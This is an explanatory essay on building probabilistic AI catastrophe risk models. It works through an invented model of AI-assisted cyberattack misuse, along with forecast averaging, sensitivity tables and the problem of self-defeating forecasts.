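The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people in two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their views on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One group put that chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

Such a question can change both groups' estimates without making them agree. Suppose each group thinks that a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. The worried group would raise its estimate to 30% if the sign appeared and lower it to 10% if it didn't, while the sceptics would move to 0.2% or 0.04%. If the sign appears, their estimates will still differ by a factor of 150. The question would do more to settle the dispute if the groups disagreed about how likely the sign was, because its appearance would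 then count against whichever group had expected it less.

### What a near miss shows

If an AI system caused serious harm before people stopped it, the incident would be mixed evidence about the model's later stages. It would suggest both that dangerous failures are common and that people can contain them.

In this invented example, two analysts both expect one serious incident a year and think each incident has a 10% chance of escaping control. The first analyst has evidence equivalent to one year of observation about how often incidents happen, and to ten past incidents about containment. The second has evidence equivalent to ten years of observation about frequency, but only one past incident about containment. Five incidents occur the next year, and people contain them all.

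| | First analyst, before and after | Second analyst, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1.4 |
| Chance that an incident escapes control | 10% → 6.7% | 10% → 1.7% |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.02 |

After the same five incidents, the two analysts are both right to update, the first by doubling their risk estimate and the second by cutting theirs by more than three-quarters. They could reduce the disagreement by recording how close each incident came to escaping control, since five incidents that people stopped easily suggest a lower risk than five that they stopped by luck.

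## How would these lessons change the design of an AI risk model?

An AI risk model built on these lessons would forecast a precisely defined event over a short period, include more than one route to it, and average the result with an estimate made separately. In the invented example below, these changes raise the estimate from 1.8% to 4%. An analyst would still have no past catastrophes to check the final probability against, and some researchers think nobody should publish such a number.

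### A small model of AI misuse

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The event to be forecast is a single cyberattack in 2027 or 2028 in which people outside any government use AI to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that laws in California and New York use these thresholds to define catastrophic risk from AI.

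| Stage | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anyone can download an AI system that passes a chosen test of hacking ability | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Attackers make at least one serious attempt with such a system | 50% | 45% |
| 3. At least one attempt reaches the threshold | 4% | 1.8% |

The first stage needs a test that outsiders can repeat. In one existing test, an AI system tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues advise fixing the computing budget and the number of tries in advance. Systems get further when they can use more computation. Ten tries give only a rough estimate, since two successes could come from a true success rate anywhere between 3% and 56%.

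The target needs a rule for deciding whether AI was involved in an attack. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record what AI contributed. The model could count an attack only if a published investigation finds that AI carried out most of the steps.

### Checking the stages

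Hazlett showed that confusing a risk per crisis with a risk per year could inflate a genocide forecast eightfold. The analyst therefore first checks that every stage covers the same two years and the same attackers.

The periods in this model do not match. The 50% is the chance of an attempt if attackers have the system for the full two years, but the analyst expects it to arrive about six months in. If attempts are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one attempt in the remaining 18 months is 1 − 0.5^0.75, or 41%. The product falls to 0.9 × 0.41 × 0.04, or 1.5%.

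The 4% has to be the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, wherever it happens. If the experts who gave that figure meant a single attempt, and expected five, the right figure would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%. Yearly totals can also cause confusion, because a thousand attacks costing $1 million each add up to $1 billion, but none of them would count here. Anterola and colleagues warn that their own estimates are yearly totals, which do not exactly match the single-incident limit in California's law.

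The next check looks for routes that skip a stage. Goldsmith's model ranked Burundi near the top before the 1988 genocide, although the country was not in crisis, because the model did not require a crisis to come first. Attackers likewise do not need a downloadable system if they can get past the safeguards on one that a company runs. Suppose this second route also has a 1.5% chance of causing the damage. The chance that at least one of the routes does so is

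1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.030, or 3.0%.

This formula treats the routes as independent. If the same weak defences made both possible, the total would be lower, though never below 1.5%.

The 3.0% is still a minimum, because there may be other routes. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current models may give only lower bounds, for the same reason. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured familiar kinds of cyberattack over new ones, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars.

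### Adding a separate estimate

The task force's instability model had a blind spot for autocracies, where the Arab uprisings began. A forecast made by a different method may have different blind spots. Goldstone noted that the model slightly overpredicts instability in countries between autocracy and democracy, while country experts tend to expect too much calm. The Early Warning Project has supplemented its model with forecasts from volunteers on a public forecasting site, who answered questions about countries the model had flagged, as GJ Open's *Early Warning Project (2018-2019)* describes.

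For the misuse model, a separate group estimates the probability of the whole event without seeing the stages. If their estimate is 5%, the analyst should first ask why it is higher than the model's 3%, since the group may have thought of a route that the model lacks. If nothing explains the gap, the analyst uses the simple average, 4%, as the new estimate.

There are too few events to show which method is more accurate and should therefore get more weight. If the true risk is 4% in every two-year period, there is a 66% chance that no such attack will happen in 20 years. Without an attack, the lower estimate would score better in every period, and a formula fitted to that record would give it all the weight, even if 5% was closer to the truth.

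Economists, who have much more data, have found the same problem. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the success of simple averages to errors in estimating weights from small samples. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that a combination with estimated weights may do worse than an equal-weight average, or even than the original forecasts. Even ideal weights may improve little on a simple average. Elliott and Liao (2025) find that large gains come mainly from discarding some forecasts and averaging the rest.

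The Early Warning Project gave its original three models equal weights to avoid overfitting to a small number of mass killings. Jackson and colleagues also favour averaging several AI risk models. They cite weather forecasting, where researchers weight models by their past skill, but AI catastrophe models have no past outcomes from which to measure skill. Equal weights make the most sense when the methods differ, so ten versions of Carlsmith's six-stage model should not together get ten times the weight of one direct estimate.

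### Finding the number that matters most

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke found that many variables with a statistically significant link to civil war added little to forecasts of it. Similarly, a stage in an AI risk model can seem important but barely affect the result. The analyst can check this by changing one input at a time within a plausible range, though these ranges are invented too.

| Input | Range tried | Total from the two routes | Average with the direct estimate |
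|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: capable system | 70–99% | 2.6–3.1% | 3.8–4.0% |
| Stage 2: serious attempt | 20–80% | 2.2–4.3% | 3.6–4.7% |
| Stage 3: attempt reaches the threshold | 0.5–20% | 1.7–8.8% | 3.3–6.9% |
| Second route | 0.5–5% | 2.0–6.4% | 3.5–5.7% |
| Direct estimate | 1–15% | 3.0% | 2.0–9.0% |

The third stage matters most, so further tests of hacking ability, which mainly inform the first, would hardly change the estimate. Experiments on how well AI-assisted attacks work against defended networks would be more useful. The direct estimate affects the average more than any stage does and has no parts to examine, which is a good reason to publish the 3% and the 5% alongside their average.

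The most important input varies from model to model. When Murray and colleagues did a similar analysis of their nine cybercrime models, no single factor explained most of AI's effect in all of them.

### Predictions with dates, and a date to stop

The 2010 instability model did best in a test on years its designers had already studied. To avoid testing on known outcomes, the analyst publishes predictions for the first stage before the period starts: a 30% chance that the system arrives by the end of March 2027, 55% by the end of June, 80% by the end of the year and 90% by the end of 2028. These predictions fit the earlier assumption that the system would arrive about six months into the period. Publishing them doesn't change the overall estimate of 4%, and a good score on them would provide little evidence about the third stage.

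Researchers can make predictions about later stages too. Murray and colleagues hope to publish advance predictions of the results of experiments that measure how much AI helps people hack. One of their models predicts that ransomware gangs will each carry out substantially more attacks combining theft and encryption once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect such a large rise, but it would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

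The share of onsets in the top fifth of the 2010 model's ranking fell from 86% to 35% in a decade, but the model had no expiry date. The misuse model expires on 31 December 2027, halfway through its forecast period, and quoting its 4% estimate after that requires a new analysis. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should also prompt an update.

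### Updating after the first stage

If a downloadable system passes the test on 30 June 2027, replacing the first stage's 90% with 100% raises the overall estimate only from 4.0% to 4.1%. The probabilities of the second and third stages already assume that the first has happened, so they don't need to change just because it did. But the analyst has also learned when and how it happened, which may be a reason to change both.

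Suppose the third stage's 4% was an average of two cases. An attack would have a 10% chance of reaching the threshold if defenders were unprepared and a 1% chance if they were prepared, and the analyst put the chance that they would be unprepared at one in three. Because the system arrived early, the analyst now puts the chance that defenders are unprepared at two in three, which raises the third stage to 7%. The system is also cheap to run, so the analyst raises the chance of a serious attempt from 41% to 50%.

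The first route now has a 3.5% chance of causing the damage. The second route's chance falls to about 1.1%, because only 18 months remain. Together they give 4.6%. If the separate group now estimates 6%, the average is 5.3%.

Other news could lower the estimate. If defenders had already used the same system to find and fix weaknesses in their networks, the probability for the third stage might fall below 4%.

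### Where the comparison with countries breaks down

However carefully an AI risk model is designed, it has no record of catastrophes to learn from. Instability researchers once had a similar shortage of state collapses, so they broadened their definition to include civil wars and other crises. AI researchers could also include smaller events. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that misuse incidents are numerous and rising rapidly, with strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks. But a model based on attacks that cost $1 million would have to extrapolate to attacks a thousand times larger, which may have different causes. Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biological attacks.

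AI systems also change more from one generation to the next than most countries do from one year to the next. In the results Anterola and colleagues list, no system released before April 2026 had completed the 32-step attack. Two systems released that month have completed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten in its most recent evaluation. A risk model fitted to the earlier record of complete attacks would have had no successes in its data.

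The change was less sudden when measured by the average number of steps completed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. Both April systems averaged 22. Tracking the number of steps would have given some warning, so gradual measures are better inputs for a risk model than pass-or-fail results.

Instability models also become less reliable when the world changes. The Early Warning Project's *Uncertainty of Our Model's Results* explains that the project's researchers can re-estimate their model every year but have no straightforward way to measure how much uncertainty these changes add to its forecasts. For AI, this unmeasured uncertainty could easily be larger than all the uncertainty shown in the table of ranges.

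### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A correct forecast can look wrong when people heed its warning and reduce the risk. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 countries a 10% risk of a crisis, and governments respond by halving that risk. Five crises begin instead of ten, so the model seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes a related problem with hospital alerts, where the usual accuracy scores do not measure how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented.

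The Early Warning Project finds it hard to judge whether its model's ten years of high forecasts for Sierra Leone were a false alarm, partly because United Nations peacekeepers arrived there in 1999 and may have reduced the risk.

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) feeds conflict forecasts into a simple model of a decision-maker choosing how many interventions to make. It estimates that acting before conflicts begin would save over $1 trillion, even if the interventions were fairly ineffective. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Rauh, 2024) adds that forecasts can make early action more likely, but that the option of intervening late can make it less likely.

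Governments often do little with a warning. According to Bressan (2024), the weak spot of the European Union's conflict warning system is its lack of mechanisms to ensure sustained preventive action. This inaction makes past forecasts easier to score, because the warnings probably changed few of the outcomes.

AI forecasts could have a larger effect, since a few companies could delay a release or tighten safeguards within days. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends separate forecasts for each possible response. A reader replied that there is usually a single forecast that remains correct after people react to it. For example, suppose the risk is 8% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by 0.6 points. Publishing a forecast of 5% then lowers the risk by three points, to 5%.

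That solution fails if the response is all or nothing. Suppose governments act only on forecasts above 4%, and their action cuts the risk from 6% to 2%. Any forecast above 4% would lower the risk to 2%, and any other forecast would leave it at 6%, so no single forecast can be right. Two conditional forecasts, 6% without action and 2% with it, would both be correct.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the condition can matter. In late 2025, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. Only five types exceeded 10% if people took practical steps to reduce the risks.

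The misuse model's 4% assumes that current safeguards stay in place. If a new rule on downloadable systems halved the first stage's probability to 45%, and the separate group lowered its estimate to 4%, the average would be 3.1%. The rule's effect is limited because it does nothing about the second route.

### Should the model have a headline number?

The argument against publishing a headline number is that people will repeat it without its conditions. They may remember the 4% and forget that one plausible change to an input could make it 2% or 9%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) assigns no probabilities to existential outcomes and uses its model only to make assumptions visible. Murray and colleagues publish numbers but advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

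Instability researchers have similar doubts, although they have real events to learn from. The Early Warning Project repeatedly re-estimated its model on random resamples of its data. The probabilities varied so much that the researchers concentrated on the rankings, which were steadier. Pakistan, for instance, ranked in the top five in at least 97.5% of the resamples. An AI risk model could rank safeguards instead of countries. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same safeguards as most helpful.

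A probability also leaves out much of what officials need to know. Margolis argued that governments given a general warning about Libya in early 2011 would still not have known whether to prepare for a coup, repression or civil war.

Supporters reply that vague words make disagreements harder to find. Two experts can both call a risk "significant" even though one means 1% and the other means 20%. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts pinpoint where they differ, and Margolis himself counted precision among the strengths of quantitative models.

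Some decisions also require a numerical estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 million and would halve the risk of an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 1.6%. At 4%, it prevents $20 million of expected damage. It would also pay for itself on every row of the table of ranges, though not if several inputs were at their lowest values together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood. A band from 1% to 10% would not settle this decision, because it includes risks both above and below 1.6%.

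The best choice therefore depends on the decision, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk standards allow words, bands or numbers depending on the purpose. A ranking is enough to choose between safeguards that cost the same, but deciding whether to buy one at all requires at least a rough probability. For the misuse model, the published forecast could read "4% for 2027–2028 if current safeguards stay in place, or 3.1% with the new rule; plausible range for the first figure, 2% to 9%; not valid after 31 December 2027."
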